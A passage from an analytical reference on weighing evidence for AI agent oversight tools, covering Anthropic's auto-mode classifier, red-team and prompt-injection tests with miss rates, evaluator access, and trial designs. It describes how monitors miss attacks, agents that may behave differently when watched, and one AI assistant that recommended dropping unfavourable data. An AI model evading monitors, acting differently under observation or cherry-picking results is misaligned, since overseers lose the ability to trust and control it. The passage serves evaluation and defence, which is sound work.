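For its second study, Anthropic used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

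Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate under auto mode at every level of severity.

However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's advice may have influenced them. Since March, the company has recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A developer who followed this advice would switch to manual approval before working on a live database, which would put the riskiest work in the manual group. If serious harm were possible only on live systems and equally likely there in both modes, manual sessions would only need to involve live systems about 2.6 times as often as other sessions to produce the whole gap.

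Other differences could hide a benefit. Sessions in auto mode can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do damage in each one. If they do, comparing damage per session makes auto mode look worse than comparing it per action would. Readers can't tell which distortion is larger without knowing what kinds of work people did in each mode.

Counting only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. The safety systems flag all 63 cases in both groups, along with some harmless sessions. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because long sessions set off more warnings, the rate is 2.4%. If they instead flag harmless sessions more often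 in manual mode, the published figures would understate the advantage of auto mode. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged. It gives only percentages, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error either.

The grading adds some uncertainty, because Anthropic reports no comparison between the model's scores and human judgement. A session record may also reveal which mode the user was in, and the model might score an action as closer to what the user had asked for if the record shows that a person approved it. That error would make manual approval look safer than it was, so it can't explain the gap.

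Even a real difference might not come from the classifier's judgement. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Auto mode sets the broad rules aside, so some of its benefit may come from reviewing commands that "manual" users had stopped reviewing. A customer who switches to auto mode gets both effects, but measuring how good the classifier is would require separating them.

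### Apollo Research's retest

The outside firm in the third study was Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, attempts to send data outside the company, and threats to safety work. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

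Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. This guards against a common problem in which a developer fixes only the cases it was shown. On these held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

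Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the held-out attacks, but a rough estimate is possible. If the old version missed 12% of them, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000. The new version would catch half of those 120 but miss about 18 (2%) of the 880 that the old version caught. It would therefore miss about 78 in total, or 7.8%. On that assumption, most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

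The net fall from 120 to 78 is a better measure than "about half" because the classifier can give different answers to the same input, as Yang and colleagues found. The old version might have caught some of the 60 newly caught attacks on a second run. Such random changes should happen about equally often in both directions, so they cancel out in the net figure.

Neither company reports whether the stronger version also blocked more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off, since a monitor that steps in early will block some work that would never have caused harm. It also raises the question of what counts as a user authorising an action, an issue on which the classifier did badly when tested with Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. Apollo gives no miss rates, so the 12% and 7% figures come only from Anthropic.

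Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But the rate on real traffic could be higher than 7%, since in March the classifier missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of artificial ones.

Apollo sells its own monitoring product, Watcher, which gives it some reason to find faults in other companies' monitors. But in the same article, Apollo invites developers of other monitors to get in touch about similar tests, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client.

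### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the fourth study from another company, Trajectory Labs. The study tested prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model.

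| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Each of three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, no permission checks | 137 of 720 (19.03%) |

The counts for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from Anthropic's percentages. Auto-review is the equivalent of auto mode in OpenAI's coding agent.

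If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% for attacks like these, by the usual 95% standard. But the attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. In the extreme case where all ten tries always have the same result, there are only 72 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere in between.

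A more basic problem is that attacks on Claude rarely succeeded in this test even without auto mode. The average success rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three models. Either auto mode or chance could have reduced two successes to zero. The study is fairly good evidence that current Claude models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence that auto mode makes them more resistant. It provides much stronger evidence for OpenAI's tool, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by 69%.

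The comparison between companies is complicated because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced attacks designed for a different one. This put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if attacks work best on models closely related to the original target, but it helped them if Anthropic had already trained them to resist whatever worked on Opus 4.7. Another complication is that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

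A fixed set of attacks can't show what would happen when somebody studies auto mode and designs an attack to get round it. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's report of successful attacks on auto mode. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* describes the sample as small.

### How far to discount a seller's evidence

Medical researchers have studied the effect of seller funding for decades. A 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. But they did no worse on standard checks such as proper random assignment of patients, and they did better on blinding.

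This pattern suggests that sponsors can usually get favorable results without running a sloppy trial. They can compare the product with a weak alternative, measure the outcomes on which it does well, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

Similar choices affect the evidence for auto mode. Anthropic compared its classifier with testers who had nothing at stake. The commands it used were plainly dangerous, and it published the new catch rates without false-alarm rates. It concludes that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure, but only the first two studies included manual review. Apollo compared an old version of the classifier with a new one, and Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with a competitor and with running without permission checks.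 Anthropic also mentions internal attack tests but gives no figures. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

Ignoring a seller's evidence would still be a mistake. Anyone with enough money could repeat the experiment on paid testers, but only Anthropic has records of what its agents did in customers' sessions. Independent researchers would have had to rely on volunteers or public complaints, which have selection problems of their own.

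Anthropic also published figures that weaken its case: the classifier missed 116 plainly dangerous commands, the strengthened version missed some attacks the old one had caught, and unguarded Claude models had almost never fallen for the injection attacks. From the last figure, readers can see how little the fourth study could prove. KnowBe4's benchmark contains nothing comparable. Readers still can't know what a seller has left out, but they can reasonably accept Anthropic's counts while doubting how well its chosen cases represent ordinary use.

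Willison (2026), an experienced outside software developer who writes about AI security, was persuaded that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

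### Access for outside evaluators

It is hard for outsiders to confirm a company's claims without access to its systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model are not enough, partly because many risks depend on the controls around the model, including whether monitors cover every place the company uses it. During 2026, several AI companies let outsiders see more of these controls, on terms that changed over the year.

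In February and March 2026, METR, the nonprofit that later found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring of subagents, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

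Anthropic kept more control over a later review of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of their review or prevented its publication, though it did neither. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but had little way to check the facts behind it.

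The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and set a standard of independence under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Critics cite the audit industry's history as a reason to worry about conflicts of interest and to want stronger government regulation.

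Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications but can still require redactions in narrow categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

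The first results show that a narrow category of redactions can cover much of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster.

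In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that a well-informed outsider disagrees with the company, but because of the redactions they can't fully examine why.

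A committee of British MPs asked for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

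OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions and does not allow it to publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report.

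Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

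Assessors should be able to talk to employees, who know where a company's checks are weak. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to do so, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

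Access can settle a question only if the company has made a claim that somebody can check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. The claims about auto mode are much easier to check. An evaluator inside Anthropic could count the sessions in each mode and how many of them the safety systems flagged, then have people regrade a random sample. They could also measure how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Publishing those totals would do very little to help a competitor build a better model.

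## Study designs that could show a reduction in risk

Even if Anthropic published every count from its flagged sessions, readers would still be comparing people who chose their own mode. The phishing trials avoided this problem by assigning people at random, and a trial of an oversight tool could do the same. But some studies are easier to run on oversight tools than on training courses, and others are harder.

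### Where the phishing comparison fails

An action classifier is easier to study than a training page because, like a mail filter, it works without anyone having to learn or remember anything. In the San Diego trial, each employee had to stay in one group throughout because training cannot be undone. A company can turn a classifier on for one session and off for the next, so the same engineer can provide data for both groups, and differences in how careful engineers are cancel out. Approval prompts are harder to study this way because they depend on a person's habits, which carry over from one session to the next.

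Researchers can also replay an agent's recorded actions with and without a tool. Phishing studies can't repeat a test on an employee under identical conditions, because the employee's memory of the first test can't be erased.

AI oversight tools are harder to study than phishing training in that the models behind agents and classifiers change every few months. By the end of a two-year trial, hardly anyone would still be using the products it tested. People's email habits change slowly, so the results of a 2021 phishing trial are probably still somewhat relevant to staff today.

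The agent may also react to being watched. It might attempt fewer dangerous actions when a person is present, or more if it treats the person's silence as permission. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes an experiment designed to study this. In two conditions, the agent works without a user. In the other four, the user says nothing, tells it to continue, says they trust it to handle the task, or asks a question. An approval step pauses the agent's first change to a file or database but never blocks a violation, so any violation reflects the agent's own judgement. Because this step exists only in the four conditions with a user, comparing those four isolates the effect of what the user says, but comparing them with the agent working alone can't separate the user's effect from that of the approval step. Since agents may change their behaviour when watched, a trial of an oversight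 tool should record what they attempt as well as what gets through.

### Replaying recorded actions

A paired replay starts from a recorded session in which the agent did something harmful. The researchers restore the files and databases to their state just before the harmful action. They then run the agent from that point several times with the tool and several times without it, because models don't always do the same thing twice. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, includes a template for branching a recorded run in this way. Researchers can use it to compare blocking an action, asking for approval and restricting the agent's permissions from the same starting point.

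Researchers have to compare a replay that uses the tool with a second replay that doesn't, not with the original recording. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave small models back-office work at a simulated online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries, and collected 62 runs in which the agent had failed. When they restarted these runs at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time without any help. A researcher who compared a tool's results with the original failures would have credited the tool with those recoveries.

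Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate of this kind of placebo replay. They tested five models as live supervisors, which saw each irreversible action before it ran, could replace one action per run, and did not know how the run would end. On the failing runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points more than the placebo did. Of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, they intervened in one to eight, usually without doing damage.

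GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards, but it gave the smallest benefit as a live supervisor. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it had seen the whole failed run, but by only 31 when it had to decide during the run. A replay should therefore show the tool only what it would have seen at the time.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose an existing safeguard catches 50% of dangerous actions and a new one catches 75%. Of all the dangerous actions, 30% are caught only by the new safeguard and 5% only by the old one. Testing both safeguards on the same set of about 42 recorded actions would usually be enough to detect the improvement. If researchers tested each action with only one safeguard, they would need about 110 actions in total.

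The recordings must be new to the tool. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes one way to ensure this, using 642 recorded failures by coding agents on 382 tasks. The researchers wrote their rules using the failures from 282 tasks and kept the other 100 tasks for testing. A tool can also do well by reacting to superficial features of the recordings. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) checks for this with 64 recorded steps and edited copies. In some copies, only the label around untrusted text changes. If a tool allows the original and blocks the copy, it is probably responding to the label.

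Replays leave out the user, who might run a blocked command by hand. They also can't undo a real payment or unsend an email, so researchers usually have to work in a simulated copy. Recordings also go out of date. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, but in 210 attempts it failed consistently on only three tasks, and on replay it recovered too often for any of those failures to be usable. A weaker agent had produced 21 usable failures on 20 of those tasks. As agents improve, researchers will need many more recordings to find enough failures to test.

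### Randomly assigning sessions or teams

Replaying past incidents is a sensible first step because it puts nobody's data at risk. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends doing this with simulated actions before trying an agent on a small part of the live system. But a company can only find out whether a tool reduces harm in ordinary work by using it there.

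In the simplest live trial, a computer assigns each new session at random to the tool or to the existing safeguard, and the company compares how often harm follows in each group. The result includes effects that replay leaves out, such as engineers getting round a block and agents looking for another route.

Engineers may switch modes, however. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Gusto describes turning off auto mode and checking each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If the analysts moved such sessions into the manual group, that group would again have a larger share of the riskiest work. They should instead count each session in the group the computer assigned it to, even if the engineer later switched. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is in the sessions that use it.

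The tool can also change how much work a session contains. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. If engineers replace five short sessions with one long one, harm per session could rise even if harm per day falls. Counting harm per engineer per day avoids this problem.

Habits can also carry over from one condition to the other. An engineer who uses a classifier every other day may get used to not reading commands and then approve prompts carelessly on the days without it. This would make the control results worse and the classifier look better. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the classifier avoids most of this problem. Team assignment also suits monitors, because their alerts often go to reviewers shared by a team. But a company has far fewer teams than sessions, so this design has fewer units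 to compare.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned an oversight tool to agents in live use and counted the harm. The closest is an August 2024 trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. In one, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, and they took over when it ran into trouble. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves. The two groups dealt with 680,676 chats over 17 days. Supervised agents were faster on the chats they were eligible to handle, but customers rated those chats substantially lower.

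The Alibaba trial compared a supervised agent with no agent, so it can't show how much the supervision helped. That would have required a third group of chats with an agent but no supervisor. Wang and colleagues found that workers rescued chats more successfully when the agent had hit a technical problem than when the customer was already upset. But chats were not randomly assigned to those two kinds of trouble, and upset customers may give low ratings however well the worker responds.

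Other companies have run randomised trials of live agents to measure sales or productivity. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a 153-day trial on 100 shopping sites that randomly assigned each visitor to a sales agent, a rival agent or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got a human instead. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), half of the participants got an agent's suggestions on security settings in Microsoft's Entra software, and the researchers measured accuracy and time. The technical obstacles to a trial of oversight therefore seem small.

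### Introducing a tool in random order

A company that intends to give every team the tool can still learn something about its effect by staggering the introduction. Every team starts with the existing safeguard, and a random draw decides when each one switches to the tool. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. The main problem is that most of the data on the tool come from later months, when other things may also have changed.

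Suppose 50 teams switch to an oversight tool in five groups of ten, one group a month, starting in the second month. The tool has no effect on the harm rate, but in the fourth month the developer releases a better model that cuts it from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 2,000.

| Month | Teams without the tool | Teams with the tool | Harm per 1,000 sessions, all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
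| 2 | 40 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

Pooled over the six months, the harm rate is 0.9 per 1,000 without the tool and 0.6 with it, so the useless tool appears to have prevented a third of the harm. Comparing teams within the same month correctly shows no difference.

Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, recommend reporting these within-month comparisons alongside the overall estimate. They also advise basing the main analysis mostly on months when some teams have the tool and others don't, here months 2 to 5. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), cite a review in which 67% of published stepped wedge trials had made the mistake of not adjusting for changes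 over time.

The problem is likely to be worse with AI agents than in a hospital, because a new model can change every team's harm rate overnight. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the same model throughout the study or by switching all teams to a new one on the same day.

### Planted tests in both groups

Real harm is rare, so a live trial can add staged dangerous actions to both groups. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers came close to this design, but the testers were not working on their own projects. In a trial, a company's engineers would see similar staged prompts during their normal work. In the classifier group, the classifier would have to receive the staged command with the rest of the session, just as it would receive a real one.

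Each dangerous command also needs a harmless counterpart to measure false alarms. *Shall We Approve?* uses such "safe twins" to compare approval systems. TS-Guard, a guard model in that comparison, blocked 8.8% of the safe twins, yet 94.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

Tests that use staged commands don't show how often agents attempt dangerous actions, or whether the tool changes that rate. Each engineer should see only one staged command, so that nobody learns to recognise them.

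### Testers who adapt to the tool

A company could measure how well a tool works against an opponent who studies it by recruiting testers with no stake in the seller. Half of them, chosen at random, would get an agent with the tool, and the other half would get the same agent with the existing safeguard. Each tester would have the same number of hours to make the agent cause a specified staged harm, and could change tactics after every failure. If the tool reduced the share of testers who succeeded from 80% to 40%, about 20 testers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

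The testers would have to work separately, because if one found a reliable method and told the others, all 20 might succeed through a single discovery. After the trial they could pool their methods, which would give a better idea of what a well-informed attacker could do.

The agent should also have ordinary work to complete in both groups. Otherwise, a tool that blocked everything would look effective because it would stop every tester. Even a well-run test of this kind can't predict losses, because it doesn't measure how often determined attackers try.

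### How large a trial has to be

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as expected.

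For a tool that halves a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0005. The part in square brackets is about 0.0015, and the squared difference is 0.00000025. Dividing the first by the second gives about 6,000, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives about 47,000 sessions in each group.

| What the trial counts | Existing safeguard | With the tool | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
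| Sessions with any harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| Serious harm, 12% reduction | 1 in 1,000 | 0.88 in 1,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Very rare harm | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 940,000 |
| Planted tests caught | 50% | 75% | 55 |
| Planted tests caught, smaller gain | 50% | 60% | 385 |

The 12% reduction is the relative effect of embedded training at San Diego. A trial of an oversight tool would need about a million sessions in each group to detect an effect that small.

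Serious harm may also be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests. If there were 20 million sessions and every alert was real, the rate would be 1 in 20,000. The monitor may have missed some cases, but an alert doesn't necessarily mean that any damage occurred.

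Planted tests need so few cases because the company supplies the dangerous actions itself. Suppose agents attempt two dangerous actions per 1,000 sessions. A safeguard that catches 50% of them lets through one per 1,000 sessions, and a safeguard that catches 75% lets through half as many. Detecting that improvement takes 94,000 real sessions but only 110 planted tests. Unlike the large trial, however, the planted tests show the same improvement only if the planted actions resemble the real ones and the tool doesn't change what agents attempt.

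Assigning teams instead of sessions increases the number of sessions a trial needs, because sessions in the same team tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if sessions in the same team are no more alike than sessions in different teams, and 1 if they are identical. The formula from Naqvi and colleagues multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation, where m is the number of sessions per team. With 50 sessions per team and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so each group needs about 93,000 sessions from about 1,860 teams.

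Observing each team for longer doesn't solve the problem, because at that correlation the trial would need about 940 teams in each group even with unlimited sessions per team. A correlation of 0.02 is high for such a rare event, as it implies that a few teams account for most of the harm. That could be realistic if only a few teams work on live systems. If teams differed much less, with a spread about as large as the average rate, a trial would still need around 40 teams in each group, and a company with 400 engineers in teams of eight has only 50 teams altogether.

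### A trial for a company with 400 engineers

Suppose this company uses approval prompts and is considering replacing them with a classifier. Each engineer starts about 20 agent sessions a week, which adds up to 8,000 across the company. Twenty a week is well below the rate of one enthusiast at Gusto, who, according to Vorwerck, started 2,425 sessions between December and early August, or about 70 a week.

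Every morning, a computer randomly assigns each engineer to prompts or the classifier for that day's sessions. Assigning whole days stops people from restarting a session until they get the mode they prefer. Engineers don't see the next day's assignment, which makes it harder to save risky work for a particular mode. Both groups use the same model and keep the same backups and access limits. For two weeks before the trial, the company runs the assignment system with prompts in both groups. A large difference between the groups in that period would suggest a fault in the system. *Selling in the Wild* describes a similar check, which 98 of its 100 sites passed.

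The main outcome is the share of engineer-days on which serious harm occurred that the engineer had not asked for, such as lost data, a leaked password or an outage. The company finds these cases in backup records, deletion logs and incident reports, and waits two weeks after each session for problems to emerge. It can't use the classifier's log, because that exists for only one group.

The trial has to run longer if engineers turn the classifier off, especially if they do so in the riskiest sessions. If harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions and each engineer runs four sessions a day, harm occurs on about 1 in 250 engineer-days. If the classifier halves that rate and everyone keeps to their assigned mode, the trial takes 12 weeks. If engineers turn the classifier off in a fifth of its sessions, and those sessions are no riskier than the rest, the measured reduction falls from 50% to 40% and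 the trial takes 20 weeks. If that fifth contains half of the harm, the measured reduction falls to 25% and the trial takes about 55 weeks.

The company could avoid the 55-week trial by excluding work on live systems from the start. This would be reasonable, since Anthropic still recommends reviewing changes to live systems by hand, but the result would not cover the work where mistakes do the most harm. The rest of the plan assumes a 20-week trial, or about 39,000 engineer-days. The company could expect about 78 harmful days with prompts and 47 with the classifier.

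**Grading.** Automatic checks pick out perhaps 2% of the sessions, about 3,100, for people to read. Two graders score each one separately, without seeing any prompts or blocks that would reveal the mode. At ten minutes a session, this takes about 1,000 hours. A random sample of the other sessions shows how much the checks miss. If the checks miss the same share in both groups, the relative reduction will still be right, although the trial will be less likely to detect it. At the end, the graders guess which mode each session used, and the blinding has failed if they are usually right.

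**False alarms and lost work.** Graders also judge a random sample of blocked and refused actions to see how many the engineer had authorised. The company records how many tasks engineers finish and how long they spend dealing with prompts and blocks. Wu and colleagues argue that productivity studies should count this supervision effort as well as output. The company should also decide beforehand how much lost work it would accept. Yan set no such limit, so could not claim that the three permission designs were equally good at letting necessary actions through.

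The company runs planted tests during the first month. It shows 110 engineers one staged dangerous command each, half of them on a prompt day and half on a classifier day, and shows another 110 a harmless counterpart. If the classifier catches fewer dangerous commands than the engineers do, the company will learn this long before it could from the harm count.

After ten weeks, a statistician from outside the project compares the groups. The trial stops early only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. With 60 harmful days recorded, the split between the groups would have to be about 44 to 16. A single disastrous incident pauses the trial regardless of the statistical result.

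Checking more often would raise the risk of a false positive. If the company checked every week and stopped at the first result below the usual 5% threshold, a useless classifier would have about a one in four chance of appearing to make a difference within 20 weeks. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar problem at a company where staff asked an AI assistant whether their experiment had a significant result in any seven-day period. In some sessions, the assistant itself recommended leaving out unfavourable days.

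**Published plan.** Before the trial starts, the company publishes the outcome measure, exclusions, analysis and stopping rule, and commits to publishing the result. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) took similar precautions in its experiments on security agents. It fixed the list and order of runs in advance and kept interrupted runs in the record instead of quietly repeating them. If the developer releases a new model during the 20 weeks, both groups switch on the same day, and the company reports the results before and after the switch separately. Each period will have too little data for firm conclusions, but a large change would be a warning that the overall result may not apply to the new model.

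If serious harm occurs in only 1 in 20,000 sessions, the same trial would take more than seven years. The company could join others in a shared trial, but the seller is in a much better position to run one. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it could have delayed the change for a random half of accounts for a few weeks. Some users would have chosen a different mode anyway, but comparing the two halves by the default they were given would have removed self-selection bias. Anthropic could have done the same when it later brought auto mode to other Claude apps.

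### Leaving a control group with the existing safeguard

The control group in this trial keeps the protection it already had, which makes it easier to justify withholding a promising safety tool from half of the staff. The San Diego control group likewise got no embedded training but still took the annual course. Leaving agents with no safeguard at all would be much harder to defend, and a company that already uses prompts would learn little from that comparison.

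In *The stepped wedge trial design*, Brown and Lilford (2006) consider a staggered introduction particularly suitable when people expect a treatment to do more good than harm, since everybody gets it eventually. Hargreaves and colleagues are stricter, and require real doubt about whether the treatment works if the delay is meant to measure its effect. They do accept the design when an organisation has to introduce the treatment gradually anyway. A company can usually turn on a classifier for everybody in an afternoon, so it usually can't justify a delay on practical grounds.

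There is enough doubt to justify a trial, because it is unclear whether auto mode or approval by hand is riskier. Auto mode's classifier did better than paid testers on plainly dangerous commands, but nobody has compared it with engineers protecting their own projects. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand.

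Planted tests involve some deception, and grading requires colleagues to read an engineer's sessions. Ho and colleagues describe a workable approach to a similar problem. San Diego's staff knew that the organisation sent simulated phishing emails, but not when, and it promised that the results would not affect anyone's employment. The university's review board examined the project before it began, and the researchers saw only anonymised data. Many software companies have no such board. Yan had no access to one either and relied on informed consent, which was easier to defend because the experiment's assistant was simulated and could not damage anything.

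Customers whose data an agent might delete have not agreed to take part in the trial, whichever group the engineer is in. Backups and limits on agents' access protect customers in both groups, but also leave less harm for the trial to detect.

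## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

Most organisations will decide whether to believe a seller's claim about an oversight tool without ever running a 20-week trial of it. The table below gives the least evidence that would support each of the four kinds of claim. The standard is this reference's own proposal, drawn from the studies of phishing training and oversight tools, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

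| Claim | Least evidence | Figures to report | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It catches staged cases | A test on dangerous and harmless cases that the developer did not use to tune the tool | Miss rate and false-alarm rate from the same test, with counts for each type of case; who wrote the cases; the version tested | The seller publishes only its best run, leaves out false alarms or changes the model without retesting |
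| It catches real cases in use | Confirmed real catches, plus a random audit of what the tool let through | Share of activity covered; estimated miss rate with its margin of error; share of alerts that led to a response | Nobody audited the unflagged cases, or the tool did not cover the riskiest work |
| It reduces harmful actions | A trial in ordinary work that randomly assigns sessions, people or teams to the tool or to the existing safeguard | Harm in each group; absolute and relative reduction with margins of error; work lost to false alarms; how many people switched the tool off | Users chose their own group, the harm count came from the tool's own log, or the seller changed the outcome measure after seeing the results |
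| It reduces losses | The same kind of trial, with lost money, data or working time as the outcome, in enough organisations that no single loss decides the result | Total losses in each group; the largest single loss; the cost of the tool, including staff time | The seller multiplied blocked actions by an average cost, or the benefit disappears when one incident is left out |

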